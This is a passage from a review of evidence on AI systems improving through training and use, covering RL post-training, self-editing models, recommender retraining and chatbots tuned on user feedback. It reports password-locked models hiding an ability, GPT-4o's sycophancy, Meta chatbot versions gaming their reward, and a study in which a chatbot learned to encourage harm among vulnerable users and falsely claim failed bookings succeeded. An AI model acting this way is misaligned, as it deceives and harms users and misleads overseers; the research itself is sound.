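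*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested rewards for partial progress on the small model Qwen3-1.7B. The base model produced the desired behaviour about 0.5% of the time. Rewarding only complete success failed to teach the behaviour, but rewarding each step raised the rate to nearly 50%. Better feedback can therefore make training work where it had failed. However, a 0.5% rate corresponds to a pass@256 (the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts) of about 72%, so the base model could already produce the behaviour by Yue's measure.

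*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) comes closer to showing a new ability. It uses families of synthetic coding problems that the pretrained models failed to solve in every one of many attempts. After a long period of almost no reward, the models' accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. A program generates the problems, so their solutions are less likely to have been in the original training data than those of public competition problems.

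The evidence on combining known skills is mixed. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of maths skills, with each skill taught separately. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but almost always failed when a problem needed both. Accuracy also stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught models to solve problems with three to five linked steps if they had first seen worked examples with two. Without those examples, the models made no progress, even though they had the separate skills.

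Practice on combined problems can transfer to longer combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems. On chains of three, these models scored 10 to 29 points higher than models trained on single problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, their models could handle more numbers and unfamiliar calculation structures, though some structures remained difficult.

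Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers seems mostly to make a model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve, and it can make the model lose a few rare solutions. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, improving much on the base model from such rewards takes exponentially many checks. Suitable practice problems and more detailed rewards can take models beyond what they could already do. Most of the experiments used open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, so they can't show what larger models would gain from much longer training.

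If capability means what a system can reliably do, the rise from 10.2% to 28.3% on new problems was a capability gain, even though pass@256 fell. Someone who asks once is nearly three times as likely to get a right answer. The base model might still suit someone who can generate 256 programs and test them all automatically.

### Models that hide an ability

It is hard to tell whether training has added an ability or only elicited an existing one, because nobody has a complete list of what a model can already do. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) avoided this problem by creating models with a hidden ability the experimenters knew about.

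The researchers collected answers to the same problems from a strong model and a weak one. They then trained a model to imitate the strong answers when a password appeared before and after the problem, and the weak answers otherwise. The password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the weak examples they used a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so the model had to learn which sentence mattered.

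The researchers then tried to recover the strong answers without the password. A few good demonstrations were often enough, and reinforcement learning often worked too. A large gain from a handful of examples is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned something new. But a short period of fine-tuning had created the lock, so it may have been easier to undo than whatever keeps an ordinary model from using an ability.

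The same question has since come up in the dispute over pass@k, about models that nobody locked on purpose. Yang tried elicitation on problems that models had stopped solving after reinforcement learning, giving the models up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning to start from. They still got most of the problems wrong. If the ability were only hidden, this much help should usually have brought it back, but the test doesn't rule out that further training could.

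### A model that writes its own training data

Reinforcement learning of this kind needs problems with answers that a program can check. An assistant that reads a new document or watches an expert at work doesn't get problems like these, so researchers have looked for other ways to update a model's weights from experience.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, in which a model writes material for its own fine-tuning, called a "self-edit". Given a passage about a historical event, for example, the model writes a list of statements that follow from it. Fine-tuning on the passage and the list changes the weights, and the model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

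An outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five, the software fine-tunes a separate copy on each, and questions about the passage show which copy learned most. The model then learns to imitate the winning self-edits. After two rounds, Zweiger and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on new passages, either one at a time or 200 together:

| Material used for fine-tuning | Accuracy, one passage | Accuracy, 200 passages |
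|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| With statements by the untrained model | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| With statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| With statements by SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Restating the text helped far more than reading it in this way, which barely helped. What the model learned about restating text also carried over to new passages. But much of the advantage came from longer and more varied text, which a better instruction can also produce. When Zweiger and colleagues told the untrained model to rewrite the passage in several ways, it reached 49.4%, more than SEAL achieved with its original instruction. Two rounds of training with the rewriting instruction raised this to 55.6%. Across the five instructions they tried, training added 2.5 to 11.4 points.

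Each passage added facts to the model's weights. SEAL also improves part of its own learning process, because the model learns the skill of writing useful training material, which makes later updates more effective. People still designed the outer loop and supplied the questions used to judge which self-edits were good.

SEAL can also choose settings for its own training. Zweiger and colleagues tested this on ARC puzzles with a small Llama model, which chose settings such as the learning rate and whether to add extra versions of the examples. The share of its choices that led to a correct solution rose from 20% to 72.5%. However, the test used only eight puzzles, all selected because they could be solved with good settings. One fixed set of settings chosen by a human solved all eight, so the model may have learned little more than a generally good set of settings.

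When Zweiger and colleagues used SEAL to update the model on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually but did not collapse. Testing each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds because it required fine-tuning and questioning a separate copy of the model. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code that changes the system, including its scaffold, but SEAL allows only training data and settings.

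### A model as its own teacher

Self-distillation starts from the fact that a model often does better with an example in its context. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, run the same model in two roles. The teacher sees a question and an expert's demonstration of how to answer it, and the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probability for each next word towards the teacher's. In symbols, the method reduces:

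D(π(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c))

Here x is the question, c is the demonstration, π(· | x) is the student's distribution over answers, and D measures how far that distribution is from the teacher's. The model gradually learns to do without an example what it could previously do only with one in its context.

Ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations trains the model to imitate someone else's text, which may be very different from its own. Here the student learns from corrections to its own answers, so its weights should need to change less. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model solved 42% of tasks alone and all of them when given demonstrations. The model given demonstrations was the teacher, and by the measure D it was about half as far from the original model as a fine-tuned copy was.

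To test new facts, Shenfeld and colleagues used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the training data for Qwen2.5-7B ended. Direct questions asked for details in the articles. Indirect ones, such as which countries needed international aid that year, required the model to use what it had learned:

| Method | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
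| Original model | 0% | 0% |
| More training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, but with the right article supplied | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation stored the facts well enough that the model could use them to answer new questions. Supplying the right article worked slightly better and required no training, but a real assistant would have to find that article first.

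Shenfeld and colleagues also used self-distillation to train one model on chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. The model improved at each skill while keeping the others. With ordinary fine-tuning, its performance on each skill fell quickly once it began training on the next. Scores on six general benchmarks also fell much less with self-distillation, although some forgetting remained.

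The gain over the original model persisted at up to 128 attempts per problem, which suggests that the model learned something new. This isn't surprising, because the expert demonstrations contained information the model didn't have. Calling this self-improvement requires a fairly generous view of what counts as the system's own activity, because the model produced its own corrections but people supplied the examples.

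Self-distillation depends on a model's ability to learn from its context. A model with 3 billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning, one with 7 billion did 4 points better, and one with 14 billion did 7 points better. Training with self-distillation took about four times as long. Some student models also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text" and used them when they had been given no text.

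A related method, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), replaces the demonstration with written feedback on the student's answer. *MulFeRL* (2026) describes the method as comparing the model's word probabilities with and without the feedback. An assistant could in principle learn this way from a failed test or a user's correction, without an expert to show the right answer.

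### Changing only a few weights

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, try to limit forgetting by changing very few weights. They replace one layer of a model with a bank of a million memory slots, of which the model uses only a small number for each word. When new text arrives, the method updates the slots that this text uses heavily but other text rarely uses. The score for slot i is:

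score(i) = (share of the new text's slot uses that go to i) × log((B + 1) / (bᵢ + 1))

B is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, and bᵢ is the number of those batches that use slot i. Suppose B is 1,000. A slot that helps with grammar might be used in all 1,000 batches, so its logarithm is zero and the slot stays unchanged however often the new text uses it. For a slot used in only nine batches, the logarithm is about 4.6. In the main test, updating the 500 highest-scoring slots at each step was enough.

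Lin and colleagues taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, then tested it on older general-knowledge questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% after LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. After sparse memory fine-tuning, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned at least as many of the new facts as with the other methods. Part of the advantage came from a different training algorithm, but the sparse method still caused less forgetting when all three used the same one.

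The original method needs a model built with memory slots. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds the slots to already trained models. It again finds little forgetting, whereas ordinary fine-tuning severely reduced performance on school maths.

Lin and colleagues tested only facts, which an assistant could also look up in stored notes. They hope the approach will eventually let agents become better programmers through experience, but a programming skill may not fit into a few hundred rarely used slots. A fact such as the meaning of "vrf" probably would, so a company might be able to teach its assistant the names in its database without making it worse at writing SQL.

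## Evidence from recommender systems

Recommender systems retrain on the choices of millions of people, and their operators test most changes on live users. These systems therefore provide far more data on usage-driven change than laboratory experiments can, though most of it is approval signals such as clicks, saves and hours watched.

### Fast profiles and slower shared models

*TransAct* (2023) describes how this works at Pinterest, where people save images called pins. If a user saves a picture of a kitchen shelf, the software immediately adds this to a list of the user's 100 latest actions. When the user next loads the home feed, the ranking model compares each candidate pin with the list, so other shelves may move up even though the model's weights haven't changed. The list works much like an assistant's notes about one user, and it would be a poor guide to anyone else's feed.

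The shared model changes more slowly. Pinterest retrains it from scratch twice a week on fresh logs. The training set in one experiment held 3 billion examples from 177 million users. If the logs show that people who save shelves often save storage boxes too, the retrained model can apply this pattern to someone who joined yesterday and has saved only one shelf.

Pinterest tested the action list on two groups, each with 1.5% of home feed visitors. The group whose model used the list saved 11% more pins and hid 10% fewer. The advantage shrank over two weeks without retraining, but held up much better with it. This is good evidence that retraining helps, though much of the benefit may be that it stops the model from getting worse as tastes and pins change.

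*Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) calls these two processes within-user learning and across-user learning. Within-user learning is personalisation. Across-user learning can help everyone on the service, but some of what the system learns may be environment-specific knowledge, such as which pins are popular this month.

### Users with no history

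A first-time user of a service has no profile, so a better first page can't come from one. Suppose an operator keeps a copy of its January model, retrains the same code on data up to June, and randomly assigns June's new users to one of the two models. If they click on 4.0% of the January model's suggestions and 4.4% of the June model's, the difference is a shared gain. The test should also include a plain list of June's most popular items. If that list also gets 4.4%, the June model may have learned little more from retraining than what is popular now.

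A field experiment at a large German news site comes close to this test. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) compared a front page arranged by an editor with one where an algorithm could replace the fourth article and reorder those below it. The algorithm combined what all readers were clicking on with each reader's own past clicks. Over 20 weeks, it raised clicks on the fourth article by about 4% on average.

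When the algorithm had little personal data, readers clicked less on its choices than on the editor's. For readers with 50 visits, it had an 18.5% advantage over the editor, so most of its value came from personalisation. Data from other readers also helped people with typical tastes. For them, the algorithm matched the editor even without personal data, and it did better on days with more visitors. Readers with unusual tastes did not benefit from the extra visitors.

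A programming error then stopped the algorithm from receiving new personal data for one week, and its clicks fell below the editor's. The drop was smaller for readers with long histories, so old data still had some value, but the algorithm needed a steady supply of new data. The experiment doesn't show whether the shared part of the algorithm improved over the 20 weeks, because it compared the algorithm with an editor, not with an earlier version of the algorithm.

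Many results for "new" or "cold-start" users come from people who have some history. At Pinterest, the action list raised saves by 17% among people who had saved nothing in the previous 28 days, compared with 11% for everyone. But the model could still read their recent clicks, so this was personalisation from a short profile. *Warmer for Less* (2025), also from Pinterest, counts people as cold-start users if they were active on only a few of the last 28 days. *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation* (2026) tests people who were absent from the training data but gives the model a short history for each. This reasonably tests whether a model has learned to infer tastes in general, a skill that applies across users, but the model still has a profile of each person.

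*Trinity* (2026) reports that a system designed for new users and new settings raised time spent on Microsoft's MSN products by 5.61% in a five-day test. Engineers had changed the model, its inputs and its training, so the result is weak evidence of what the system had learned from use.

### Live comparisons and held-back groups

Platforms usually test a change by assigning users at random to the old or new version. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports a typical case from the video app Kwai in Brazil. For seven days, 14.64% of devices kept the existing recommender, while 7.32% received one with extra components for predicting long viewing, sharing and interest in new items. Usage time per device was 0.37% higher with the new version. Random assignment makes it likely that the new version caused the increase, although a week is too short to show whether it lasted.

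*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 specialists, most of them from online platforms. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and a typical one lasts between three days and three months. The specialists thought short-term gains rarely become long-term losses. In an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

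Adding up the results of separate experiments can still overstate progress, because two changes may bring the same benefit. A held-back group avoids this by keeping an old version while everyone else gets all the updates. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports on such a group at Netflix, in an experiment that covered 8.56 million subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. Subscribers who received the updates watched 0.37% more hours, played something on 0.21% more days and tried 1.2% more titles than the held-back group.

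These gains are small but well measured. People also gave 0.57% more positive ratings, but positive ratings fell slightly as a share of plays, and the ratio of positive to negative ratings barely changed. The recommender seems to have led people to watch a little more without clearly helping them find titles they liked better on average.

Netflix's result reflects two months of engineering more than learning from use. The updates included new model designs, new inputs and different weights for signals such as plays and ratings. To isolate learning from use, an operator would have to keep the code fixed and withhold only the retraining, as Pinterest did for two weeks. Operators can also withhold a single component. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a two-month test in which one group had no filters for outdated items. People with the filters dismissed fewer items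 and saw slightly more varied feeds.

### Replaying old logs

Live tests are slow and can annoy users, so researchers would like to test a new algorithm on old logs. But a log records only what people did with the items they saw. If the old system showed sports news mainly to sports fans, researchers can't tell from its logs how often other readers would have clicked.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, solved this for Yahoo's front page with logs in which the site had chosen articles at random. Their method goes through the log one visit at a time and asks the new algorithm which article it would have shown. If its choice matches the article the reader saw, the method keeps the visit, counts any click and lets the algorithm learn from the result. Otherwise, it discards the visit. The estimated click rate is then:

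click rate = clicks on kept visits / number of kept visits

With K articles to choose from, a random choice matches the algorithm's with probability 1/K, whoever the reader is. The matching visits are therefore a fair sample, and Li and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased if visits are independent. The drawback is that the replay discards all the other visits. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) describes a log of about 40 million Yahoo visits with about 20 articles available at a time, so a replay would keep around 2 million.

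Li and colleagues replayed a week of visits for several algorithms. The table divides each click rate by the rate for random articles:

| Method | Relative click rate |
|---|---|
| Random articles | 1.00 |
| Simple learner that ignores who the reader is | 1.60 |
| Most-clicked article, chosen with hindsight | 1.62 |
| LinUCB, which learns what different readers like | 1.80 |

The published gain of 12.5% compares LinUCB with the simple learner. The comparison with hindsight is more demanding, because no algorithm that gives everyone the same article could have identified the winners in advance. LinUCB still did 11% better, so taking account of the reader clearly helped. It described readers mainly by their closeness to five groups with similar tastes, so one person's clicks could improve the choices for others in the same group.

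Because replay assumes that visits are independent, it can estimate whether readers will click today, but not whether today's recommendations will change what they want or whether they return.

### Comparison with a popularity list

A list of the most popular titles, the same for everyone, shows how much a service can achieve without personalisation. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated what would happen if Netflix switched to such a list. They fitted a statistical model of viewing choices to data from two million American subscribers, then used it to predict engagement under other recommenders:

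| Recommender | Predicted engagement, with the current system at 100 |
|---|---|
| Current system | 100 |
| Matrix factorisation, Netflix's method ten years earlier | 96 |
| Most popular titles | 88 |
| Random titles | 84 |

Random recommendations would keep 84% of current engagement, partly because viewers can search for titles or continue a series they have started. Personalisation accounts for 12% of engagement. Matrix factorisation, which predicts a viewer's tastes from patterns in many people's viewing, would capture 8 of those 12 percentage points. The current system also works from viewing histories, so the remaining 4 points come from using them better. This is a gain in the shared system, although engineers produced it.

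These figures depend on the statistical model because Netflix did not actually show two million people a random list. Zielnicki and colleagues checked the model with a smaller experiment that randomly showed people more or less of certain categories. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles correlated at 0.86 with the results. This supports the model for modest changes, but replacing the whole recommender would be a much larger change.

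The held-back group gives another reason for caution. The gain of 0.21% in two months, if repeated, would add up to about 13% over ten years, roughly three times the predicted 4%. Those two months may have been unusually productive, or later improvements may replace earlier ones instead of adding to them.

### Larger shared models

Some platforms now use generative recommenders, which treat a person's history as a sequence and predict what comes next, much as a language model predicts text. Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, increased the main part of Netflix's model from 2 million to 1 billion weights. They measured accuracy by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the model ranked the title a person chose first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third and so on, then averages the scores.

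With the training data fixed, larger models ranked titles better, but by amounts that depended on the task. Xu and colleagues fitted this curve:

P(N) = P₀ − (N/N₀)^(−a)

Here N is the number of weights, P is accuracy, P₀ is the ceiling that accuracy approaches as N grows, and N₀ and a determine how quickly it does so. For short-term viewing, the ceiling was 0.604, and the largest model had nearly reached it. For long-term taste, the ceiling was only 0.311, but the largest model had more room left to improve. A larger model can therefore predict more accurately from the same usage data, but adding weights alone won't raise accuracy above the ceiling.

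Xu and colleagues then ran the largest and smallest models for a million users without changing what anyone saw. The larger one scored 22.5% higher on long-term taste and 28.1% higher on titles that had been missing from its training. These gains can't all be due to size. The larger model also had a different training target and took descriptions of titles as input, which probably explains much of its success with new ones.

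In the same study, when the model's information about viewers was 48 hours old, its accuracy fell by 41% for short-term viewing but by at most 4% for long-term taste.

*Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (Chen, Su and colleagues at Meta, 2026) found that prediction errors change predictably with the scale of training, whether a proposed change makes the model better or worse. Engineers can therefore use small training runs to reject changes that are unlikely to help at full scale. People still propose the changes and pay for the larger models, so improvement with scale is not by itself self-improvement.

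### Learning from choices the system steered

A recommender influences the clicks it later learns from. Suppose readers would click on article A 10% of the time, article B 12% and article C 5%. The system shows each to 100 people, and by chance A gets 11 clicks, B gets 9 and C gets 5. If it then shows only A, it will collect thousands of clicks on A but no more data on B, so it can't correct the error. Its click rate still rises, from about 8% to 10%, because it has stopped showing C, but showing only B would have raised it to 12%.

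In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney and colleagues (2017) simulated a feedback loop in which recommenders retrain repeatedly on choices they have influenced. Other recommenders in the simulation trained only once. *T-RECS* (2021) explains that each simulated user picks one item from a list, based on its position and an imperfect idea of how much they will like it. The loop made users' behaviour more alike than recommendations that matched their true tastes would have, with no corresponding benefit to users.

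In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang and colleagues used theory and simulation to find conditions under which users' interests or the items they see become increasingly extreme or narrow. *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (2020) summarises their remedy, which is to show some items at random and keep a large pool of candidates. In the example above, a few more random views of B would eventually show that B was better.

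Results from live systems are mixed. At Netflix, the two months of updates made viewing less concentrated on hits. A standard index of concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays, with most of the shift going to moderately popular titles. This counts against the idea that better recommenders must make everyone watch the same things. But the recommenders in both groups learned from choices they had influenced, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of this feedback loop.

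In the German news experiment, the algorithm narrowed the range of topics each reader clicked on, and the effect grew with repeated visits. Pinterest's action list initially reduced the variety of topics people saw by 2% to 3%. Hiding a random stretch of recent actions from the model during training limited the drop to 1% without reducing saves. A service can therefore spread attention over more titles in total while each person sees a narrower selection.

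Feedback can also strengthen a real improvement. Pinterest's engineers saw a larger gain after giving the action list to everyone than in the test. They suggest that better feeds led people to save more, which gave the next model better data. This is about as close as these systems come to improving through their own use, but the engineers had no control group once everyone had the list.

The loop can bias even a randomised test, because the old and new algorithms often train on the same pool of clicks. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) describes a test that assigned whole countries to each version. The new version recommended more recent content, and people with the old version began to consume more recent content too, because their recommender was learning from the other group's clicks.

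Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove that sharing data between two algorithms during a test can reverse the result. An algorithm that never tries unfamiliar items can learn about them from the other algorithm's experiments, without losing performance by experimenting itself. It wins the test but does badly once it serves everyone. A warning sign is that overall results get worse as the apparent winner receives more traffic. Keeping the two groups' data separate prevents this, but each algorithm then has less data to learn from.

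### When clicks and preferences come apart

Misleading headlines can raise clicks for a while and drive users away later. Sigerson and colleagues describe a Facebook test that stopped using several measures of content quality, including one for clickbait, in some users' feeds. These users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active than other users after two years. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy", watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group by three months. Such reversals may be rare across all experiments, but they are most likely when a change affects quality, which is also when a rising click rate would be most misleading.

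A recommender might also raise its click rate by changing what people want. Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes respond to what they see. One recommender learned only to maximise engagement, while another also received a penalty for shifting tastes. The scores below show how well their recommendations suited the same users by different standards:

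| Standard | Engagement only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes as the recommender had shaped them | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' original tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

An operator sees only the first row, because it can observe only users its system has already influenced. It would therefore choose the recommender that matched people's original tastes less well. The simulation shows that engagement data can hide this problem, but not how common the problem is, because the researchers chose how easily tastes would change.

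A change in a user's tastes also isn't always bad. Someone who learns to enjoy jazz through a music service's recommendations may be glad of it, even though those recommendations would have scored poorly by their original tastes.

The narrowing in the German news experiment could be a real shift of this kind, or the algorithm may have become better at finding interests that readers already had. The site could test this by returning some readers to the editor's page and checking whether their choices became more varied again.

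### Progress against weak baselines

Even an accurate score can exaggerate progress if the older method in the comparison is weak. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural-network recommenders from leading conferences. They could reproduce 7 with reasonable effort, and simple methods, such as recommending what people with similar histories chose, could often beat 6 of those. In a larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible systems. If researchers tune a new method carefully but leave the old one on its default settings, the new one will tend to win even if it is no better.

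Live tests reduce this problem because the usual baseline is the system that already serves customers, but the choice of baseline still matters. In autumn 2026, the Chinese shopping site 1688 tested a generative recommender that had learned from several specialised models. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports that the value of sales was 25.3% higher than with a traditional recommender and 3.4% higher than with the site's existing generative recommender (95% interval 0.8% to 6.1%). The 3.4% figure is the right measure of the new training method's effect, since most of the 25.3% came from improvements that 1688 had already made.

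The 2019 findings concern academic methods published between 2015 and 2018, and they don't show that recommenders have stopped improving. Netflix's predicted 4% advantage over matrix factorisation, a method it once relied on, suggests real progress, though the gain is modest for ten years of work.

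## Evidence from language models retrained on live use

Language-model developers have started tuning models on usage data, as recommender operators have done for years. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer, or a keypress accepting a suggested line of code, works much like a click. Many of these outputs can also be right or wrong, so testers could check whether correctness rose along with approval, but developers have published far more about approval.

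### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT's users, then about 500 million people a week. The model had become sycophantic. It flattered people and, by OpenAI's description, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how that happened.

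OpenAI trains each update partly by reinforcement learning, using reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

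A small increase in the weight given to predicted approval can make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks about a poor business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If one change gives approval 15% of the total weight, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.65. If a second change raises that weight to 30%, the flattering reply wins by 0.69 to 0.68, a reversal that testing either change alone would have missed.

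Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the experts who try out each new version said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the experts' impressions and released the model.

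By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let bad behaviour block a release even when user trials look good, to give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes to let volunteers try a model before release.

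Another planned remedy was to let users choose from several personalities. This could help people who dislike flattery, but those who enjoy it could still choose a flattering personality, so the answers they receive wouldn't become more accurate.

Approval seems to have risen in the trial, but OpenAI reported no rise in correctness. Neither account gives scores. The company changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up signal.

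### Hearts and helpfulness at Meta

Meta has published figures for a similar reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained the company's chatbot to earn more of the heart emojis that users can attach to a reply. They first trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart. They then used its predictions as a reward alongside two others, for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, three versions of the chatbot each answered at least a million prompts:

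| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users give a heart to about 1 reply in 1,000, so the 28% rise means about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The 9.7% gain has a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats every prompt as independent, although one person can send many.

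The chatbot's helpfulness score fell as it received more hearts. That score comes from a model trained on annotators' choices, so it doesn't measure correctness directly. But Han and colleagues found that their heart predictor was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and they considered it useful only for tone and style. The chatbot's most visible change was a more cheerful tone.

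The chatbot also learned to say goodbye. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version that put the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing.

Meta took a more cautious approach with the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, found users' reactions too noisy to serve as the main reward, so they relied mostly on trained annotators. They also predicted whether users would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up, but used these predictions only to help select training examples. In week-long trials, seven of the eight versions they released to the public raised engagement.

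The exception was version 12. The model that scored replies during training rated version 12's replies above its predecessor's on 70.7% of prompts from users, but on only 43.7% of internal prompts. Version 12 had learned to produce what the scoring model rewarded on user prompts, and engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team has since treated a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

Over the whole project, the rate at which the characters followed instructions rose from 59.2% to 84.8%. This is a gain in capability, but annotators had tried to make the characters break their instructions and rewrote the responses that failed, so it is weak evidence of what the model learned from ordinary users.

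### Learning which users reward manipulation

Meta's chatbot adopted a silly habit with everyone, but a model could also learn a harmful habit and show it only to the people who reward it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Their chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies, and the researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings over several rounds.

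In one setting, users told the chatbot about a temptation such as taking drugs. Most users rated sensible advice highly, but 2% gave high ratings for encouragement to give in. The chatbot learned to recognise this minority from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. In the main experiment, the descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result didn't depend on that particular hint.

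This is a form of personalisation that maximises approval, and the resulting rise in the average rating would look like an improvement. When only 2% of users rewarded harm, standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between the retrained model and the original, because the tests didn't include the cues that set off the behaviour.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Adding safety examples had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved scores on standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In a booking task, however, this filter only changed the form of the deception. Without it, the chatbot learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. With it, the chatbot tried to talk users out of booking instead.

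The researchers decided how the simulated users would rate harmful replies, so the study can't show how many real people would reward them. Later evidence from real users is less dramatic but raises the same concern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automatic classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations showed severe potential to distort beliefs. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

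Training on ratings alone would therefore reward some of these conversations. The study doesn't show that Claude learned the behaviour this way, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. An assistant can also cause such harm without retraining, by saving a user's false claim in its memory.

### Code completion that updates several times a day

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which uses a model to predict a programmer's next edit. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the suggestion, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept it. The system handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions.

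In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether the model can then suggest changes elsewhere in the code.

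This kind of training needs users' reactions to the current model's suggestions, and each update makes the old data less suitable. Cursor therefore releases a new version, collects reactions to it, adjusts the weights and starts again. Releasing a version and gathering the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

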